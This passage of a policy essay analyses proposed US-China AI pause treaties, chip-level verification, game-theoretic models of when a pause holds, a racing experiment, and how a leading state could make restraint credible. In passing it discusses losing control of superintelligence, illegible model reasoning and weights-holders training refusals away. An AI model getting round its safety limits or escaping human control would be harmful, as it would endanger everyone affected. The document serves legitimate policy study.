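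Limits built into the hardware would lengthen the warning. A government that wanted to train a large model would first have to replace the cables between thousands of racks, or defeat a lock inside every chip. How long that would take is uncertain, since the locks don't exist yet and a state might have prepared a way around them. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the longest warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they prefer to keep the chips because existing AI is useful.

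The proposals also differ in who could turn off chips. The draft treaty would let the Executive Council do so remotely, but the council needs consensus, so a violator could block the order. Plan A would let each country turn off the other's chips. Chips in American data centres would stop unless China kept sending them coded messages, and Chinese chips would depend on the United States in the same way. Neither country would need the other's consent to act, but either could threaten to cut off the other's AI in a quarrel over Taiwan, and a false alarm could shut down much of both economies. Under an agreement with monitoring alone, a false alarm would not interrupt any services.

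Davidson's main objection is that Plan A lets compute keep accumulating, by about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase makes recursive self-improvement about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year before the deal would then take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040, when detecting a violation after three days would be too late.

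The threat to destroy the new data centres, which the project calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, is supposed to prevent this. The name recalls nuclear deterrence, but the incentives are different. A nuclear power holds back because it fears retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from carrying out the threat the plan depends on, because retaliation would destroy its own data centres and eventually most of its factories and robots, which the plan also places within its rival's reach.

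The destruction would also leave the two countries unequal. In Plan A's version of 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent. Both also keep some older chips in storage, in the proportions from before the deal, when the United States had ten times as much compute as China. If all other compute were destroyed, the United States would again have ten times as much. China would therefore have a strong reason not to punish an American violation, and an American president might even see some benefit in the deal collapsing. China would keep the methods it had learned, which would offset part of its loss.

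Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres after a violation without human approval. This might make the threat believable, but it conflicts with the understanding Bessent described in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

A simpler remedy would be to stop building compute and let methods improve slowly. Less compute would then be available if the deal failed. But new methods leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and the resulting models might reason in ways people cannot read. Davidson leans towards starting this way because it is easier to add data centres later than to persuade anyone to demolish them. The draft treaty restricts both methods and the growth of compute, which avoids the problem but gives up far more uses of AI.

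### Whether verification can make governments willing

Technical verification can give a government that is willing to pause more confidence in doing so. Good verification makes cheating less likely and reduces what a state loses if its rival cheats, because the state finds out sooner. But it does little to change the mind of a government that would rather race even if its rival held back.

*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* relays the view that China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that enshrined American superiority, and that the United States will insist on staying ahead. Plan A offers equality, so at present the American president may be harder to persuade to sign it than China's leader.

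The designers' first reply is that the draft treaty gives governments a reason to join, since only members could buy advanced chips or run large data centres. That could work on most countries, but hardly on the United States or on a China that makes its own chips. Their second reply is that fear of AI will change what governments want. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building while it develops. This is reasonable preparation, but fear can fade. If a pause prevented accidents for five years, a new president might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

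Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he has in mind to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, when hundreds of officials worked together daily although the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. The alliance shows that rivals can cooperate closely without much trust, but the two countries had a visible common enemy in Germany, and their alliance ended soon after Germany's defeat. He puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if they do.

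Rodriguez and Cox report that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, partly because slower American progress would slow China too. One rule he favours would make AI companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and development. To enforce it, American inspectors would have to learn to tell the two uses apart, and could practise in data centres that a court can order a company to open.

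## When both sides would keep to a pause

A verified pause can last only while both governments do better by keeping to it than by cheating or racing openly. Plan A and the draft treaty explain how inspectors would look for cheating, but not how likely they must be to find it, or how much inspection each government would pay for. Gan works out both in a game between a leader, currently the United States, and a follower, currently China.

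### The payoffs in Gan's game

Each government either keeps to the pause or secretly advances its AI, and its payoff depends on what both do.

| What happens | Payoff to this government |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

In the calculation behind these numbers, each government values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at 4, and it expects half of that control if both pause or both race. A catastrophe, which would destroy all of this value, has a probability of 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A pause by both is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose the inputs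 for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both governments race.

### How much monitoring a pause needs

Monitoring makes cheating less attractive because inspectors may discover it in time for the other government to restart its own programme. Both sides then race, and the cheating government gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *q* is the chance of discovery within the response window, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* on average, while compliance is worth 2.5. Cheating no longer has an advantage once *q* reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

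Gan assumes that inspectors are equally likely to discover a secret programme at any moment. If they make *m* discoveries a month on average, the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383. In the main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, so the leader has 12 months to respond. Deterrence then requires 0.032 discoveries a month (0.383/12). At that rate, inspectors would need 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

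Monitoring must also be cheap enough for both governments to prefer the deal to a race. Gan sets the cost to each at 27*m*. Since a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither government will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. Monitoring can be both sufficient and affordable only if the response window is long enough:

*w* ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

With a shorter window, the monitoring that would deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

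Deterrence in this sense does not make a pause safe. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. The threat still works because a pause is already worth most of what a breakout would bring, and a return to racing would leave the government much worse off. If the two governments spent their whole gain from the pause on monitoring, a breakout at the start would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would cost more than three times the gain. It is hard to imagine the US Senate approving a treaty on those terms, even if it gave both sides good reason to comply.

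Nor does adequate monitoring guarantee a pause. It only turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which can still end in a race.

### Why the response window shrinks

Neither country's AI advances during the pause, but Gan assumes that their compute keeps doubling every six months. So a follower that cheats in the second year must make as much progress as one that cheats on the first day, but has much more compute.

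| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the pause is worth less than a race, which is valued at 1.0. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but the governments would rather race than pay them. Anyone watching only the gap between the two countries' models would see no change, because the follower's new strength is in its data centres.

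The date depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | How long the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 months |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
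| The leader would have 60 per cent of strategic control instead of half | 2.9 months |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | It cannot begin |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous, which gives both governments more to lose by ending it. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the length of Gan's pause, which is 36 months. After 31.8 months, too little of the pause would remain for a cheat to catch up. A five-year pause like Plan A's would probably need even cheaper monitoring or a limit on compute. If compute stopped growing, a late breakout would start with no more chips than an early one, and the window would stay open unless somebody secretly found better methods. This favours restricting compute, as the draft treaty does, over letting the stock grow, as Plan A does.

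The last two rows of the table have opposite implications for a government that wants to widen its lead before it negotiates. A follower with little compute needs longer to catch up, which gives the leader time to respond. But a follower that expects a smaller share of control gains less from the pause and is more tempted to break out. Gan treats the two effects separately, so the model does not show which would be larger.

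A more dangerous race does not necessarily make a pause easier to keep, either. Gan also ran the game with the risks from his simulation of AI development, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. If the follower broke the pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart and join such a race, so its threat to respond is empty and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but the pause holds only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race ends in catastrophe 28 per cent of the time, the threat is believable at once, but after a few days the pause is no longer worth the monitoring it requires.

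The 6.89-month figure also depends on Gan's assumption that a breakout gives the follower its advantage as soon as it passes the frozen leader. In his simulation, that lead would not last. Even if the leader waited out the full 36 months, it would restart with far greater research capacity and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can do something decisive before losing it, such as disabling the leader's data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to cheat would raise its chance of winning the race. If winning means finishing first, Gan's follower would gain nothing by cheating, and the pause would be much more stable than the 18.9-month figure suggests.

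### Whether the race is a trust dilemma

Gan assumes that a government prefers a successful breakout to a pause. Katzke and Futerman deny this for superintelligence, so they call the race to build it a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game.

If this is right, inspectors only have to reassure each government that the other has not started cheating, which is easier than making cheating unprofitable. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work, and that trust would grow as each side watched the other comply.

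In Gan's game, which of the two positions holds depends on the chance that a lone breakout causes a catastrophe, which the game sets at 20 per cent. If that chance were above 34 per cent, even a successful breakout would be worth less than the pause, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma even without monitoring.

The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general rule. Suppose that a state which builds superintelligence alone gains *V* if it keeps control of it and loses *D* if it does not. If the chance of losing control is *p*, building alone is worse than a pause by both when

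*p* > *V* / (*V* + *D*)

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, *p* has to be above 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race to a rival, because neither side can lose the race while both are pausing.

A reader of the essay objected that leaders may value winning much more than the argument implies. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. The teacher replied that few government leaders are thinking about life extension yet. If they start to, the objection will apply most strongly to an elderly ruler whom nobody can vote out.

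Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use the older name but make much the same comparison. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that two countries tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation. Game theory cannot determine how dangerous superintelligence would be or how much its owner would gain, and governments will act on what they believe about both.

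### When the leader pauses and the follower races

These arguments mostly treat the two states as equals, but Roussel and colleagues' model lets one be ahead. Each state either races or pauses to make its AI safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1, so a harm of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

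Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Trust", both racing and both pausing are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races.

The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Its columns give the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

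| Outcome | Cost of losing control: equal states (50%) | Moderate lead (73%) | Large lead (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 | Below 1.4 |
| Both racing and both pausing are stable | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 |

When the leader has a large lead and the cost is 2.5, for example, the follower has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both states pause. If the follower races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38 per cent, which it considers worth the danger. The leader could race too and restore its 88 per cent chance of winning, but the chance of catastrophe would then be 15 per cent. By pausing, the leader accepts a 62 per cent chance of winning and cuts the chance of catastrophe to just under 6 per cent. Neither government then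 has a reason to change its choice.

By the same formulas, this outcome appears only when the lead is large enough to give the leader more than about a 79 per cent chance of winning. A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause alone but the follower less willing to join in. A state level with its rival would match a pause once it rated the harm from losing control at 1.6, but a state far behind would do so only at 3.6, because joining would mean giving up its best chance of overtaking. If both states rate the harm at 5 and one has a large lead, the only stable outcome is for both to pause, whereas equal states could still end up racing out of mistrust. Amodei's plan to widen the American lead first would therefore help if Beijing is very afraid of losing control of AI, but could make agreement harder if it is only moderately afraid.

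Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more afraid. They point to warnings from leading researchers, to new AI safety institutes, and to a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. But the polls they cite are American, and a pause also depends on what the follower's leaders fear.

These thresholds are a limited guide to policy because the model uses a single number to set both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so a state that takes fewer risks is automatically slower. The model therefore can't represent a government that believes it can race both quickly and safely, as some surely do. The state that pauses also keeps a good chance of building superintelligence first, so its "pause" is closer to pacing than to the complete halt in Gan's game.

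### An experiment with paired races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people make choices, rather than assuming, as formal models do, that players calculate. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival technology companies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

In each round a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points at once. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But each unsafe move raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a player who always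 chose unsafe development, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups made the unsafe choice about 56 per cent of the time. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, made it 64 per cent of the time.

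The game's rules help explain why so many players took the risk. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each, while two who never did would average only 7 at the highest risk level. But even the smallest lead won the whole 100-point prize, so a player whose rival always chose safe development could take it with a single unsafe move, at a 10 per cent risk of a setback.

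Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made one, after accounting for the player's own last move and position. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result was barely statistically significant, and only when the researchers also accounted for each player's opening move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make the unsafe choice. Because every move also depended on the whole race up to that point, none of these patterns proves that one move caused the next.

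The experiment shows that people can fall into a reckless race even if they do not particularly like taking risks. The participants could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk, which is more than any inspector could tell a government. But they had no agreement, no way to talk, and no way to punish recklessness except by being reckless themselves. This suggests that transparency is not enough without an agreement.

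The experiment is much weaker evidence of how likely states are to race. The players stood to earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee, and they decided alone, within two minutes. A government has advisers, intelligence agencies and companies lobbying it, and it can take months to decide. In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the winner, whereas a runaway AI could harm the loser and everyone else. The Soviet Union was behind when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But one case and a weak statistical result give little reason to expect China to do the same.

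### What an authoritarian rival would change

None of these works includes regime type, so a dictatorship would make the same choices as a democracy with the same payoffs. An authoritarian follower could still change the results through several of the inputs, and Gan's formulas give a rough idea of how much.

Secrecy is the most obvious problem. Gan assumes that the same spending on monitoring yields the same number of discoveries in both countries, but inspectors in a closed country would get less help from journalists, courts and employees. If each unit of spending yielded fewer than 57 per cent as many discoveries in China as the example assumes, the pause could not begin.

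Gan's game also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. It leaves out the danger of letting inspectors in, which worried Khrushchev and Saddam Hussein. A ruler who feared what inspectors might reveal would subtract that danger from the value of the pause. If the danger came to more than about 0.64, or 43 per cent of the gain from cooperating, the ruler would prefer to race from the start.

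An ambitious follower might also care more about control. If China valued sole control at 6 and the United States valued it at 4, a breakout would tempt China more, and the pause would hold for between five and six months instead of almost 19. A democracy might value control as much as a dictatorship does. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei wants democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".

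The democracy's own fears also matter. Gan's two tests leave out the payoff of 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances, because they assume that a government will not cheat if it cannot profit by it. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing might cheat anyway. With the least monitoring that deters cheating, Washington could still accept the pause at the start if it put the chance of cheating below 36 per cent. If it regarded domination by an authoritarian state as a disaster worth −5 instead of 0.6, that limit would fall to 11 per cent. A democracy might therefore reject a deal with China that it would sign with another democracy, even if both rivals were equally likely to cheat.

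Roussel and colleagues assume in their model that both states expect the same harm from losing control of AI. A government that censors discussion of AI's dangers, or punishes officials who bring bad news, might underestimate that harm. If one of two equally advanced states put it at 10 and the other at 1, the first would pause and the second would race. But a ruling party that fears anything it cannot control might take the risk of a runaway AI more seriously than an elected government whose economy depends on AI companies.

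Democracies could also weaken the agreement by responding slowly. In Gan's main example, the pause cannot begin if the leader would need more than about five months to restart after discovering a breakout. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States took almost eight months to resume its own tests in the atmosphere.

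## If China took the lead in AI

As of December 2026, China is about six or seven months behind the United States in AI, so a Chinese lead is hypothetical. The possibility still matters, because an agreement signed while China is behind might have to survive China taking the lead. China also faces the same problem in reverse today, since the United States is ahead and China finds its promises hard to believe.

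### How China could get ahead

Amodei worries most about an American slowdown that outlasts the American lead. China could also take the lead by discovering a much better way to train AI. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that senior American officials said they were surprised when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Better algorithms had helped DeepSeek use much less hardware than American companies did. But such a lead might not last, since American companies could run the same method on many more chips once they learned of it.

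Chips are the main obstacle to China taking the lead. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and by late October no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶. To overtake the United States, China would probably have to make far more advanced chips itself, or the United States would have to lose its chip supply from Taiwan. Even a war over Taiwan would not put China ahead at once, because American companies would still have most of the chips already installed.

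China could also lead in using AI without having the best model, and such a lead would hardly show up in benchmark scores. Bauschard imagines an American model that solves the hardest mathematical problems while Chinese AI runs in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Analysts at RAND think that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with accidents and disruption.

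### What people fear from a Chinese lead

The most serious fear is military. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. Such a state might quickly develop better drones, missile defences and cyberweapons. It might also win concessions over Taiwan or trade without fighting, by threatening to shut down another country's ports.

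A second fear is that China would export surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch 16 million, and few governments could afford that. AI could read messages and track faces with a small fraction of the staff. Chinese companies already sell cameras and policing software abroad. Chinese law obliges them to help their own government, so a foreign ruler who bought such a system might also expose his country to surveillance by Beijing.

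As the leader in AI, China could also write the global rules for it. Other countries would probably build on its models and adopt its technical standards. China's existing AI rules treat political content as a matter of safety, and a world body under strong Chinese influence might do the same.

Finally, people fear that authoritarian power would become permanent. Dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers refused to shoot or officials changed sides, and AI could replace both. This could happen inside China even without a lead in AI, since a government needs only adequate AI to control its own people. To impose such a system on the whole world, China would need a decisive strategic advantage.

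### Whether a lead could become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. He argues that once AI can do AI research, it could advance from roughly human level to far beyond it within months.

Suppose China is seven months ahead of the United States in AI and automates its AI research, which then goes ten times as fast. By the time the United States does the same seven months later, China has made progress that would have taken 70 months at the old speed. Even if both countries then advance equally fast, the United States stays seven months behind, and that gap now equals almost six years of progress at the old speed. If China can turn that lead into weapons within seven months, it can use them to stop anyone from catching up.

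Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt the last step. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that expects to win a war may still be unwilling to lose a major city. If the attacked country has 1,000 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, about ten would get through. At 99.9 per cent, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of at least one getting through. To be 90 per cent sure of stopping them all, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one, and it could not rehearse against the real arsenal.

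This calculation assumes that each warhead must be stopped separately, but a cyberattack that disabled the command system could stop many at once. People who believe in a decisive advantage expect superintelligence to find such shortcuts. Nuclear powers try to avoid losing many weapons at once by spreading them among submarines, aircraft and land bases. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a forthcoming study in which Coates considers a decisive advantage unlikely for technical reasons.

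The size of the arsenal also matters. Against 100 warheads, a success rate of 99.9 per cent would be enough for the same 90 per cent confidence. China has several times fewer warheads than the United States, so an American lead in AI threatens China's deterrent more than an equal Chinese lead would threaten the American one.

It is also uncertain how quickly superintelligence would arrive and take effect. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects it to arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries, and factories would have to build its inventions. If this takes years, a follower seven months behind has time to respond. The recent acceleration that Amodei describes is evidence against a slow arrival, but it does little to shorten the time needed to build a fleet.

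Bauschard lists manufacturing, energy, minerals and engineering talent among the strengths that matter besides good models, and China is strong in all of them. If manufacturing capacity limits what the leading country can do with AI, a Chinese lead could be more dangerous than an American lead of the same length.

A few months' lead seems unlikely to let China permanently dominate a nuclear-armed United States. China could still use that lead to pressure weaker countries, and other governments might fear something worse, even if mistakenly.

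### Why the leader's promise is hard to believe

If China were far ahead in AI, it could promise never to use its AI to threaten another country's survival. It would have good reason to, because frightened rivals might otherwise attack before its advantage was complete. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines whether the United States could make such a promise believable. By "restraint", the paper means deciding not to exploit an AI advantage, rather than slowing development.

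The paper identifies two main difficulties. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may not restrain it after AI has transformed its power. A trillion-dollar fine would hurt China now, but not if AI had made its economy many times larger. The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, either because a new leader takes over or because the current one becomes more ambitious once domination looks possible. Even an honest promise does not solve this, because the people who make it can't know what they or their successors will want.

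States often try to prove that their intentions are good through costly signals, which are actions a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. A simplified version of the paper's game, with invented numbers, shows why this is so difficult for a state that leads in AI. The leader knows whether it is peaceful or aggressive, but the follower does not and must decide whether to start a war now. Each side loses 10 if there is a war. Domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a peaceful one.

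Suppose the leader tries to prove that it is peaceful by spending money on something visible, such as dismantling weapons. A peaceful leader would pay up to 10 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 110, because it would avoid the war and later gain 100 from domination. It can match any payment a peaceful one would make, so the follower learns nothing from the payment. Regular future payments have the same weakness if the leader must make them whatever it does.

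A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise works better, because even an aggressive leader would keep its promise if the penalty were at least 100. But a penalty that large is hard to find. Damage to the leader's reputation would probably fall far short, since a state that dominated the world would no longer need others to trust it.

The paper therefore considers deposits that a state would lose if it attacked. China could keep many of its AI chips in a third country and use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if China broke its word. China would then have to attack its rival and the host at the same time. But the deposit would have to be enormous, and losing it would matter less if China could soon build better chips at home.

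All this assumes that the follower is certain the leader will gain a decisive advantage. It would actually be unsure, so a modest promise might be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose Washington sees an 80 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that China is about to get it, and a 50 per cent chance that China would use it to end American independence. The combined risk is 32 per cent. If war would be a fifth as bad as losing independence, attacking looks worthwhile when the risk is above 20 per cent. If Chinese promises reduced the chance that China would use the advantage this way from 50 to 30 per cent, the combined risk would fall to about 19 per cent, and Washington would not attack.

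### Removing the option of attack

A leader could go further and make an attack impossible, which the paper calls a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, or that refuses to help attack another country even when its own government orders it to.

Nobody knows how to build reliable limits into an AI. Developers can't yet guarantee that a model will refuse forbidden requests, and anyone with its weights can cheaply train the refusals away. To verify the limits, outsiders would have to check every known system and be satisfied that no secret ones existed. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make a scientific discovery that led to a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. The paper also warns that permanently fixing an AI's principles would make mistakes hard to correct.

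One of its more speculative ideas is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Active shields would reassure rivals only if they made up most of the arsenal and neither side could trick their sensors. Another is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres if their owner strikes first. A loose precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

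### Which of these measures China could use

The paper does not specify how other countries could adapt its proposals. Some of them require little more than a government decision, but others depend on institutions that China does not have.

| Measure | What would make it believable | Could China use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | Other states can punish a broken promise | Yes, but weak alone |
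| Appointing cautious officials | Outsiders can follow their careers and arguments | Partly, because China reveals little about internal debates |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the rules AI models follow | Outsiders can read the rules and test the models | Yes for public models, hardly for military ones |
| Requiring the legislature's consent for a first strike | The legislature can refuse | No |
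| Reporting secret weapons and covert action to legislators | The legislators are independent | No |
| Chips that block dangerous uses | Foreigners can inspect the chips | Yes, if China admits inspectors |
| Chips held abroad as a deposit | The host can resist Chinese pressure | Yes |
| Active shields and automatic penalties | Foreigners can inspect the weapons and triggers | Only in theory |

China's legislature, courts and press are not independent of the Communist Party leadership. China would therefore have to rely on measures that foreigners can check or enforce themselves. These are also the most intrusive, so China would have to accept more inspection than a democracy would to earn the same trust.

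The American advantage in making credible promises of restraint is smaller than it looks. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without the approval of Congress, and that they can conceal covert action from most of its members. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a first strike by machines, which could involve no soldiers and end in an hour. The paper also argues that American voters would be unlikely to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

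China could also reassure other countries by continuing to publish its models' weights. Chinese companies have done this more than American ones, and it gives other countries copies that Beijing can't take back. The concession would be believable because it would shorten China's own lead. But companies could stop publishing with the next model, and the government could keep its best systems secret.

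### China's view of the American lead

Beijing already has to judge whether the United States would exploit an AI advantage, and some American statements give it reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies could use military superiority in AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They add that Chinese strategists regard mutual vulnerability as the basis of stability between unequal nuclear powers. A lasting American advantage would end that mutual vulnerability.

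Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. There is little sign of such alarm so far. Mazarr finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition in which the spread and use of AI matter as much as having the best model. These experts may be calm because they believe no lead will be decisive, and American claims that a lead would be decisive could change that.

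### Rare earths as a real Chinese lead

China already leads in rare earths, 17 metals that other countries need for electric cars, wind turbines and missile guidance. It produces about 69 per cent of them and has about 85 per cent of the world's processing capacity, according to *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025), a report in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim. Other countries have ore, but refining plants take years to build.

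In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands both countries claim. Japanese traders soon reported that shipments of rare earths from China had stopped, and the disruption lasted about two months. China denied ordering an embargo, and scholars still disagree about whether it ordered one. Japan released the captain within weeks, but it began to stockpile the metals, use less of them and finance an Australian producer. Over the next decade, China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent.

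China also had export quotas that applied to every country, and it cut them sharply in 2010. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. China argued that the quotas conserved a scarce resource and protected the environment, but the WTO ruled against it in 2014. China removed the quotas at the start of 2015.

China, an authoritarian state, obeyed an international ruling in a field it dominated. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how China would act if it led in AI, because its exports had fallen short of the quotas for several years and it gave up little by complying. A similar complaint might not reach a final ruling today, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

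China later returned to export controls, this time on national security grounds. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was widely seen as retaliation for American limits on chip technology. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Its October rules went much further. *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, explains that even a foreign company would have needed China's permission to export goods with more than 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earth material.

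President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). He and Xi then agreed on a truce in South Korea, and China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences in force. In return for the suspension, the United States reportedly delayed a rule extending its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

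China has since extended the truce for short periods at a time. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October rules by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. The analyst Bonnie Glaser, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stresses that China has not dismantled its controls and still forbids exports for American military use.

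China's behaviour over rare earths suggests that it would use a lead in AI to bargain. It won concessions within weeks, but it stopped well short of domination because the United States could hurt it in return. Each threat also gave other countries a reason to find new suppliers.

AI would give China less leverage than metal refining does in one respect. No one can replace a refinery in a few months, but a hospital that lost access to the best Chinese model could switch to an American one about six months behind. The leverage would grow if the gap widened, or if a country had built its power grid and government offices around Chinese systems. China could also cut off an online AI service immediately, whereas a factory can keep working for a while on stockpiled metal.

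### The draft controls on AI exports

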